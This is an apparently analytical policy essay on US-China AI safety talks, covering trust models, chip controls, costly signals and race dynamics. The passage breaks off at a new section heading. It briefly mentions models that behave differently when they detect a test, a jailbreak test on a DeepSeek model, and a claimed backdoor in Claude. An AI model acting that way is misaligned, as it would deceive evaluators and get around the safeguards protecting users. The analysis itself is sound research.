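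Meetings can be useful even when the two sides quarrel. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that Washington should keep talking because it learns from the talks where Chinese AI is going. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, she added that staying away would leave Washington less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason not to send their best engineers to the talks.

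### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The pledge still allowed ordinary espionage. To prove a breach, an accuser had to show who the hackers were, that a government had knowingly supported them, and that they meant to help business. The theft of a fighter jet's design from an American manufacturer shows why intent is hard to prove, because the same files help both an air force and an aircraft company. Kimmel calls the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable", since neither country accepts the other as a judge of intent.

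Private measurements nevertheless showed a large fall in hacking. *Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, reviewed 72 groups that the company believed worked from China or in support of the Chinese state, and found 262 break-ins since early 2013. The number active in a month fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

Most of the fall came before the pledge, and FireEye dated its start to mid-2014. The company suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American legal action. FireEye could count only what it detected, so some of the decline may reflect hackers becoming more careful. The pledge probably confirmed a change already under way and may have prolonged it.

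The threat of sanctions did more to produce the pledge. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profited from hacking, and in late August American newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese firms. Xi, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate. The two presidents announced the pledge on 25 September, and Obama never imposed the sanctions.

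The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, and the next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies. By then the two countries were in a tariff war, so China had less goodwill to protect. The agreement had also never included a procedure for settling accusations. A promise not to train AI models "for malicious purposes" would have the same defect.

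### Taiwan, military incidents and trade

Taiwan or a military incident triggered most of these cases. China refused another meeting in November 2024, when its defence minister declined to see Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called it the first breakdown of those talks in a year. China's defence ministry blamed American conduct over Taiwan. China punished the US this way only days after Xi and Biden had agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons, a safety commitment made through a separate channel.

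China has usually answered trade measures with trade measures. The first big chip controls, in October 2022, are a good test of this because several channels were already closed and China could easily have kept them closed. Instead, it agreed to resume climate talks five weeks later. After the remote-access rule of November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. But it also asked to settle the matter "through consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

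China then extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony while it waited to see how Washington would enforce the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

China had behaved quite differently over Taiwan two months earlier. Sources told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that China would cancel the September summit if Washington first approved any new arms sales to the island, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Xinhua reported that in Shenzhen Xi also linked the danger of "major setbacks" to Taiwan, while on trade he asked the two sides to address each other's concerns.

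The comparison has weaknesses. China was the host in November, and the usual trigger, a US arms sale to Taiwan, was missing in 2026 because a $14 billion deal had stalled, as Wu (2026) reported in late September in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*. Nobody can tell what would have happened to the AI talks if Washington had approved the deal and issued the chip rule in the same month. Arms sales also don't always stop diplomacy. The United States announced a record $11 billion package in December 2025, and Trump still went to Beijing in May.

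One older case comes close to a suspension of talks over trade restrictions. In September 2018 the United States penalised the Chinese military's procurement department and its director, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian fighter jets and missiles. The penalties included a ban on US export licences. China called its navy chief home from a US visit and postponed talks between the two militaries' joint staffs. Li later became defence minister, and in June 2023, while he was still under sanctions, China refused a meeting between him and US defence secretary Lloyd Austin. Because the penalties targeted part of the Chinese armed forces, the case is better evidence of how China responds to sanctions on officials than of how it responds to limits on commercial chips.

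No documented case shows a chip rule or a tariff closing a safety channel by itself, so the claim that chip controls end dialogue is too strong. If Kulacki is right, though, such measures build resentment that makes the next Taiwan dispute more damaging. A new arms package for Taiwan would be a more immediate threat to the incident channel than a new chip rule if the AI talks were still separate from trade, but they no longer are.

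### Trade officials in charge of AI

Bessent and He Lifeng lead both the economic negotiations and the AI talks, which has advantages. Both are senior enough to get decisions that a department head in a foreign ministry could not, and they meet often. Economic talks may also be better protected against a dispute over Taiwan, since China left them off its list of cancelled and suspended talks in August 2022 and wants tariffs lowered.

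Trade measures have interrupted trade talks before. In September 2018, China called off a round in Washington after Trump announced tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods. A similar cancellation now would also stop the AI talks, even if neither government had any complaint about AI safety. The trade truce expires in January, so this could happen soon.

Another danger is that either side can give up a safety request to get something on tariffs or soybeans. Kimmel recommends leaving export controls to the economic channels, where officials already discuss them. That advice made sense when different officials handled trade and AI safety, but now a Chinese negotiator can raise chip licences and model testing with the same American in one sitting. Kimmel also warns that governments sometimes want a dialogue mainly to add to a short list of summit results, and a trade negotiator under pressure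 for an announcement has a strong incentive to use it that way.

Bessent's authority over chips has also been uncertain. In May, he told CNBC that he had no knowledge of approvals for H200 sales and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In early November, with the administration divided over chip sales abroad, he challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to CNN reporting cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Later that month, his department helped write the remote-access rule. He can now speak about chips with more authority, but Chinese officials also have more reason to see him as partly responsible for the restrictions when he asks them about safeguards.

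Expertise may be the hardest gap to fill. The Treasury has some experience with AI and hacking from its work with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses that new models could exploit, but this is little help in judging whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen or behaves differently when it detects a test. Kimmel notes that most people who can judge such things work in AI companies, universities and safety organisations, and that both governments have only begun to recruit them. He proposes that Washington ask for public comments on the AI dialogue, as it did for the Board of Trade, and set up a working group that starts by sharing information about weapons risks. Bessent and He could then make the political decisions and leave the technical work to people who understand the models.

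## How restrictions affect trust, and the case for reassurance

Even if chip controls do not close safety channels by themselves, they could weaken cooperation by changing what each government believes about the other's motives. A Chinese official who thinks the controls exist to keep China weak will expect Washington to break a safety agreement as soon as doing so benefits the United States. The damage from a new restriction depends on how much it changes Beijing's existing beliefs about American motives.

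### The security dilemma

The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

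Chip controls create a similar problem. The US government may sincerely want to keep advanced processors out of Chinese weapons, but those processors also run hospital software and train chatbots, so a control strict enough to hold back the Chinese military also holds back much of the Chinese economy. American manufacturers can say the same about China's rare-earth controls.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited is what most strongly drives the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can risk cooperating first to see what its rival does, but a state that cheating would ruin has to assume the worst. In AI, each government fears that if it slows down, the other will secretly carry on and gain a decisive advantage in hacking or warfare.

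### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. As Yoder and Haynes explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Kydd assumes that each state is either benign or hostile. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than take advantage of it, while a hostile state has the opposite preference. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. A state's trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign, so two governments can trust each other in this sense without sharing any values.

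Suppose China has to decide whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI model. The numbers below are invented and show how good each result is for China.

| | United States restrains itself | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China restrains itself** | 3 | −2 |
| **China races** | 1 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the United States restrains itself, China can expect 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, from restraint and *p* from racing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is at least 0.5. For simplicity, the example assumes that a defensive United States would always reciprocate and a hostile one never would, so *p* equals China's trust. In reality, a defensive United States would also need to trust China before it held back, which makes cooperation harder than in the example.

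China starts with a trust of 0.6. Restraint is worth 1.0 and racing 0.6, so China holds back. Washington then announces a new chip restriction. China thinks that a defensive American government would have done this with a probability of 0.5 and a hostile one with a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives China's new level of trust:

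(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.45

Restraint is now worth about 0.27 to China and racing 0.45, so China races, even though it would still prefer mutual restraint and even if the United States was acting defensively.

With these probabilities, a single restriction ends cooperation only if China's trust was between 0.5 and about 0.64 beforehand. If it started at 0.8, cooperation would continue after two such restrictions and end after a third.

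The effect on trust also depends on how much the restriction reveals about American motives. If China thought that even a defensive government would impose it with a probability of 0.8, trust would fall only to 0.57 and cooperation would continue. Recent rules may be closer to this case. After four years of chip controls under two presidents, Chinese officials probably expect more of them from any American government, so they learned less from the remote-access rule of November 2026 than from the first controls in 2022. That could be one reason Xi still welcomed Trump in Shenzhen three days after BIS filed the rule. A gloomier explanation is that trust was already below the threshold for cooperation, and the two presidents could meet warmly because neither was risking anything.

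Governments can also cooperate with less trust if being cheated would hurt them less. If China lost only 1 when the United States cheated, perhaps because it could detect the cheating early, it would need a trust of one third, and the fall to 0.45 would not stop it from cooperating.

### The case for reassurance

Some analysts conclude that Washington should practise reassurance, which is restraint that requires sacrifice and is meant to show a rival that one's aims are defensive. They argued this especially strongly in 2026 because several American moves came around the time of talks.

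During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Anthropic published a policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The company called for tighter controls on compute for Chinese developers and for action against distillation. It also supported safety discussions with Chinese experts and said a large American lead would help such discussions. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that the paper did not explain how those discussions could survive the diplomatic effects of "sharper competitive denial". In a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, he argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to illicit copying, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical safety talks harder.

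The Chinese reaction partly supports his view. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized it for advising Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. But China's foreign ministry confirmed the new AI dialogue five days after the paper came out, so a hostile document from a private company did not deter Beijing.

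In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue and to stop treating every development in AI as part of a rivalry. Five days after her article appeared on 3 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and in November the remote-access rule came just before the Shenzhen meeting. The meetings went ahead anyway, but neither produced much on AI. She thought talks needed a minimum of mutual confidence to achieve anything.

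Establishing trust before cooperating may matter more to Beijing than to Washington. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao wrote that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy usually treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. China has not applied this strictly, since it agreed to the incident channel during a month of open quarrels over AI. Xiao recommends starting narrow technical cooperation without waiting for trust.

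In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai Cuihong (2026) of Fudan University argues that the security dilemma is a paradox in which the more each country relies on a technological advantage for its security, the less secure both may become if they have no shared guardrails. Her argument therefore allows competition and safety rules to coexist. Cai expects the United States to keep controlling key technologies and does not make lifting controls a condition for talks. She also rules out "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters, which limits how far China could reassure the United States in return.

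### Costly signals and graduated steps

Promises of good intent are easy to make, so a hostile government would make them too. A costly signal is an action that a hostile government would be much less willing to take than a benign one. In the example, suppose Washington has imposed the restriction and China's trust has fallen to 0.45. Washington then publicly decides against a further restriction that it could easily have imposed. On the same probabilities, a defensive government would hold back 50% of the time and a hostile one 10% of the time, so trust rises to 0.81. But if a hostile government would hold back 40% of the time, in the hope of gaining more later, trust rises only to 0.51.

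The first step must therefore be large enough that a hostile state would not take it, but small enough that a nervous benign state would. Kydd argued that two benign states can always find such a step, however little they trust each other at first.

Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. They randomly paired players for a two-stage game with small cash prizes and gave each player either benign or hostile incentives. Players knew only the chance that their partner's incentives were benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The researchers also varied how much money was at stake in the first stage.

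Signals worked in the direction Kydd had predicted. When the first stage had almost nothing at stake, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move revealed little about whether a player was benign. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of them. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second stage when the first had involved medium stakes. But initial trust mattered much more than Kydd had expected. When there was a one-in-three chance that a partner was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at medium stakes.

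The behavior of American students playing for a dollar, without being able to talk, is a poor guide to how Chinese officials behave. The Chinese sources (Xiao, Cai and the state press) show how commentators describe American restrictions in public, where they have reasons to support their government, but none of these sources measured Chinese opinion before and after a restriction. The fall from 0.6 to 0.45 in the example could therefore be much too large or much too small.

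During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out how a government might use such signals. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) sets out the rules of his method, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a new policy and takes a step on its own that is large enough for the rival to notice but too small to put its own security at risk. It invites a response without demanding a particular one, because a tense rival would probably think any specific demand excessive. If the rival responds, the first side takes a larger step. If not, it keeps taking small steps for a while and responds to aggressive moves in a limited way.

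Bunn's main example is President Kennedy's announcement on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too. The Soviet Union paused its tests without announcing it. Within ten days, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within about six weeks they completed a treaty that limited testing. Each then announced cuts in its production of nuclear material, with informal consultation but no detailed negotiation or verification.

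Kennedy had advantages that an American president would lack today. The Cuban missile crisis was over and the Soviet missiles had gone, as Bunn points out, whereas the chip dispute is still growing. A rival can also detect a halt in atmospheric nuclear tests much more easily than a halt in training runs at a data centre.

Osgood's method also involves a trade-off between safety and credibility. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that a government can reverse conciliatory steps without losing much if they fail. This makes the steps safer to take but less convincing, since a hostile government could take them and change course later.

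In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed modest measures along similar lines, under the name "AI safety in parallel". To build trust as well as reduce risk, such measures would have to include something that a government bent on holding China back would refuse to do. For Chinese analysts, chips are the obvious place to look. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls them the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue.

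The United States could, for example, promise to add no civilian AI companies to the Entity List for a year, or exempt medical and university work from the remote-access rule. Chinese customers would notice the difference, and the United States would give up some of its power to slow China down. The United States could also tell Chinese programmers about software flaws that American models discover. This would give up flaws that American spies could have used, but it would also protect Americans who use the same software. China could let foreign researchers test a model that is unusually good at hacking before releasing it openly, or delay the release, though the developer would lose some market share by delaying.

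### How concessions can fail

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap in AI, Domino Theory reports. The 2024 Geneva session gives this some support, since the Chinese delegates wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But Washington did not offer to lift any there, so nobody learned whether China would have given something in return. Osgood proposed addressing this worry by keeping the early steps small, so that a rival who accepted them without reciprocating would gain little.

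A rival can also mistake a concession for a threat. After the United States loosened its policy on H200 chips in January 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. The terms required testing in the United States and gave the US government a share of the revenue. Fudan University says that these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting them could look like recognising American authority over the supply chain. Trump instead attributed the lack of sales to China's desire to develop its own chips. The policy is a weak test of reassurance, however, because the administration attached several conditions to it and never presented it as a step towards trust.

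Ending chip controls would not remove American fears either. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) lists dangers from Chinese AI that include stronger military systems, hacking, espionage and help with biological weapons. It also worries that other countries will come to depend on cheap Chinese open-weight models. Most of these fears would grow if China had more chips.

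### Distillation, sanctions and a backdoor notice

The disputes of 2026 show that mistrust can build around AI models as well as chips. Shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, the White House science office issued a memorandum on distillation, alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models, mainly by actors based in China. When Anthropic made similar accusations, Chinese commentators repeatedly called this "the thief crying thief", according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Many Chinese outlets said that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data taken without permission.

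The quarrel grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier. Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported on 21 July. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Other proposals under discussion would put Chinese developers on the Entity List or stop American companies from hosting their models. Cai told the Chinese news site Guancha that these measures could amount to a ban without a formal announcement. The threat of sanctions was especially awkward for the AI dialogue because Bessent was about to lead the American side.

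In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on safety grounds and said this would require China's help, but he also urged Washington to keep its chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Triolo had predicted this reaction in May.

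China has made security accusations too. Xiao reports that the China National Vulnerability Database, which records software flaws, announced what it called a backdoor (a hidden way into the system) in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. Xiao gives no technical details, and such a flaw could be deliberate or a programming mistake. Alibaba was also among the six companies that Washington accused of distillation in September, so each government had reason to suspect that the other's security warnings served commercial interests.

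Chip controls probably make distillation more attractive, because a developer with few chips has more to gain from learning from another company's model. American officials and companies then cite distillation as a reason for tighter restrictions. Looser controls might weaken that cycle, but American developers would still object to rivals copying their models, and Alibaba would still have to decide whether Claude was safe to use.

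## Negotiating from strength: whether a US lead helps a safety deal

Critics of reassurance want Washington to build the largest AI lead it can and negotiate afterwards. They argue that a lead would give the US time to be careful, make China willing to negotiate, and let the US set the terms. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, an American developer might use a year's lead for safety testing while China refused to negotiate.

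### McGuire, Anthropic and Bessent

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, made the fullest case for negotiating from strength in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He argued that Beijing will accept no serious limit while it thinks it can catch up. He recommended limiting the dialogue to safety while applying "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He estimated that China was eight months behind and thought such controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months.

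McGuire expects a wide and growing US lead in AI to frighten Beijing enough that it would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on America's. He thinks China would then comply because the US could use its superior models to detect cheating. According to Domino Theory, he also told Politico that a lead would let Washington develop the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

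Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most direct case that a US lead would provide time for safety measures. If Chinese developers catch up, the company argues, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that this lead would help safety talks and also get democracies "favorable terms".

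Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. It competes with cheap Chinese models and hopes for a future in which Chinese companies sell little outside a small group of autocracies. It also asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks on models like its own are illegal. Anthropic could still be right, but it would profit from tighter controls even if they did nothing for safety, so its support is weak evidence that they would improve safety. The paper does not specify how much American developers should let their lead shrink for the sake of caution.

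Bessent made the other two claims during the Beijing summit. He told CNBC (2026) that the United States could hold full discussions with China "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead. He said Washington would write best practices that reflected American values and "roll those out to the world".

### What a lead does in a race model

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

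A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution (*s* = 1), the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. That win would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so the follower would take fewer precautions and the leader would have to do the same.

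This stops when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.4. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.2, and losing is worth 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut further. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

For any lead Δ, the follower gives up when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*). The leader's safety level *s* is therefore Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

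| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The model supports Anthropic's argument if enmity stays the same. But halving enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead does, and a policy that doubles both leaves the danger unchanged. Only the follower's enmity matters here, because the leader cuts corners only as much as it must to stay ahead of the follower. Chip controls could therefore leave the race as dangerous as before if they widen the gap but also convince Beijing that an American victory would be a catastrophe.

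Armstrong and his colleagues also found that risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because this knowledge lets them calculate how much safety they have to sacrifice to win.

When both teams know the capabilities, the follower in this model never wins, so its carelessness never causes the disaster. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, concludes that a wide gap can be more dangerous than a close race, because a follower that is far behind may see a gamble as its only chance. A larger lead can make the leader more careful and the follower more reckless, and the overall risk depends on which effect is stronger.

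Chinese developers may already be taking such risks. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic treats these figures as a reason to keep China behind, but one would also expect them from labs that are behind and have no time to spare. They could equally reflect different habits or weaker customer demand for safety, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

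### How large the lead is

Most estimates of the Chinese lag in late 2026 fall between two and ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag will keep growing until a better Chinese model appears. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months.

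The gap looks wider in hacking, a central concern of the official talks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American government test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

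The measured US lead depends heavily on the choice of test. In early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Two weeks later, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, three points below the best American model, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Artificial Analysis then added harder reasoning tests, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more tests that it keeps private. In early December, Kimi scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi, 2026).

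New models that American companies released in November account for part of that change. The use of private tests probably accounts for more of it, because developers can tune a model to public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the American lead could be larger than it looks. Even so, none of the measured leads is close to the 18 or 24 months McGuire hopes for.

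It is also uncertain whether controls can create such a lead. An article in Lawfare argues that the gap narrowed during three years of escalating restrictions. McGuire blames loopholes, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should show whether he is right about renting. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, suspects the American lead may now grow for another reason, because the best models increasingly help build their successors.

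The nearest rival matters most when a developer decides how long to test a model, and Anthropic's nearest rivals are American. In Qi's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, while Kimi is 18 points behind. Anthropic would therefore face close competition even without Kimi. American companies may be less hostile to each other than the two countries are, which would help. But a national lead gives American developers time to be careful only if they agree to use it that way or their government makes them.

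By the time of the Beijing summit, Washington had done little to require AI companies to act on safety. Bessent told CNBC in May that everything the companies did with the government on safety was voluntary. Trump later signed an executive order that set up a framework for managing model risks with the companies (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

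### What happened with nuclear weapons

Nuclear history offers little support for the idea that being behind makes a country accept limits. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority to control the technology and offered to give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the plan failed. By 1960 the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two countries still had not agreed to any limit on their arsenals.

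McGuire says that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This is slightly too strong, since both countries had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions there. But the hotline and the limited test ban followed within nine months of the crisis. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders lack urgency because they have never been through a similar crisis. If he is right, fear of a shared catastrophe did more to bring about these agreements than American superiority, which had existed for years without producing similar ones.

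The agreements of 1963 also left the Soviet Union free to catch up. When President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers in January 1964, the Soviets refused because it would have kept them behind. By the time formal talks on limiting such weapons began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many long-range land-based missiles as the United States. The two countries agreed on the first limits in 1972.

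A later case fits McGuire's argument better. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983, but returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The American build-up gave Moscow something to bargain for, but the United States was answering missiles that the Soviet Union already had, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime.

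China has behaved much like the Soviet Union of the 1960s. In 2020 it declined to join arms talks with the United States and Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at its foreign ministry, said China would take part at once if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Kimmel considers China's pursuit of nuclear parity the closest parallel to its behaviour in AI.

However, China did sign the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, when it was far behind. It had finished its own tests two months earlier, and the treaty applied equally to everyone and didn't cap warheads. The AI equivalent might be a rule requiring every developer to check whether a model helps people make pathogens. Such a rule would slow China down much less than a cap on computing power.

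The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited in a way that favours McGuire. A few hundred nuclear warheads can deter a country that has thousands, so China could safely refuse talks while it was behind. Being behind in AI may be less safe if the leader's models can break into the follower's military networks at will. McGuire's plan depends on Chinese leaders coming to believe this and concluding that a deal would protect them better than building chips and models faster.

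### Reasons to refuse a deal

China's military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, according to McGuire. He cites this as a reason to pressure China, but a country that sees arms control this way would become more suspicious of proposed limits as the US lead grew. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has already warned that safety talks could become a form of containment, according to a September column in Jewish World Review.

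Saying openly that the purpose of the US lead is to set the rules makes this worse. Science and Technology Daily summarised Anthropic's preferred future as one in which the United States dominates the making of AI rules and standards.

Leading powers have sometimes set the terms of international agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most other countries eventually joined, though China did not until 1992. But the two powers had to agree with each other first, and they promised the other countries help with civilian nuclear power and talks on disarmament.

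MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by having technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, instead of bargaining over limits. Neither country's actions would depend on the other's. They cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which each government affirmed something it already wanted to do, so that only the timing and form of the announcement had to be negotiated. The size of the American lead hardly matters for this kind of exchange. McGuire would reply that such exchanges cannot produce the harder agreements, which would require China to give something up.

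A lead may also weaken the leader's interest in a deal. In May, Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to propose during a competition and that the United States was ahead "by a lot", according to Geopolitechs. By the September summit, he was arguing for unfettered development to keep the American lead, The Business Times reported.

Xi called for safeguards at that summit, but he has not yet committed to restricting any particular models or uses. His call still fits the claim that the country that is behind is more willing to negotiate. But Washington was the reluctant party, which is a problem for McGuire's plan because the US would have to accept limits on its own models when its lead was largest.

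### Telling the two views apart

Further summits will provide little evidence on whether a US lead helps a safety deal, because supporters of pressure and supporters of reassurance can both explain them. A better test would be a US lead that grows without any new restriction. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was close to such a case, and Bessent can cite the talks that followed as support for his view. But Mythos also made both governments worry about criminals, so the case does not show that the American lead persuaded China to talk.

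China's offers in safety talks would be better evidence of whether a US lead helps than its attendance would be. If the remote-access rule works, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If McGuire is right, Beijing should then become more willing to restrict dangerous models and should ask for limits on American ones in return. If it asks only for chips, or turns down safety measures it had been considering, that would be evidence against his view. If the case for reassurance is right, offers should come after Washington holds back a restriction it could have imposed, even though the gap between US and Chinese models has not changed. That case fails if China accepts such restraint several times and gives nothing in return.

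Washington may spoil both tests by tightening one rule and relaxing another in the same month, as it has done before. It is easier to check whether a lead makes developers more careful, because this does not require guessing what Beijing thinks. American companies know how long they tested each model and which tests they cut short. Outside evaluators could compare this information for models released when Chinese rivals were close, as in January 2025, and models released when the gap was wider. They would have to separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google racing one another.

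## Chips and other chokepoints as bargaining leverage

To get a safety commitment from China, the United States would have to give it something it wants in return, and the obvious candidate is access to American chips. Being ahead in AI does not by itself give Washington anything to trade.

### The chokepoint effect

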